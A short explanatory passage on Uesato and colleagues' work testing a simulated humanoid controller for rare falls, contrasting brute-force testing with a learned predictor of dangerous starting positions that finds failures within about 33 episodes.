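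In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, a simulated humanoid that had trained for 300,000 episodes fell about once in 110,000. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate was no higher than that, a tester would need about 330,000 episodes without a fall, more than it had trained for. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a network to predict which starting positions lead to a fall, using data from earlier versions of the controller that fell more often. By testing the most dangerous positions first, they typically found a fall within 33 episodes. The method uses only whether each episode ended in a failure, not when the failure happened.
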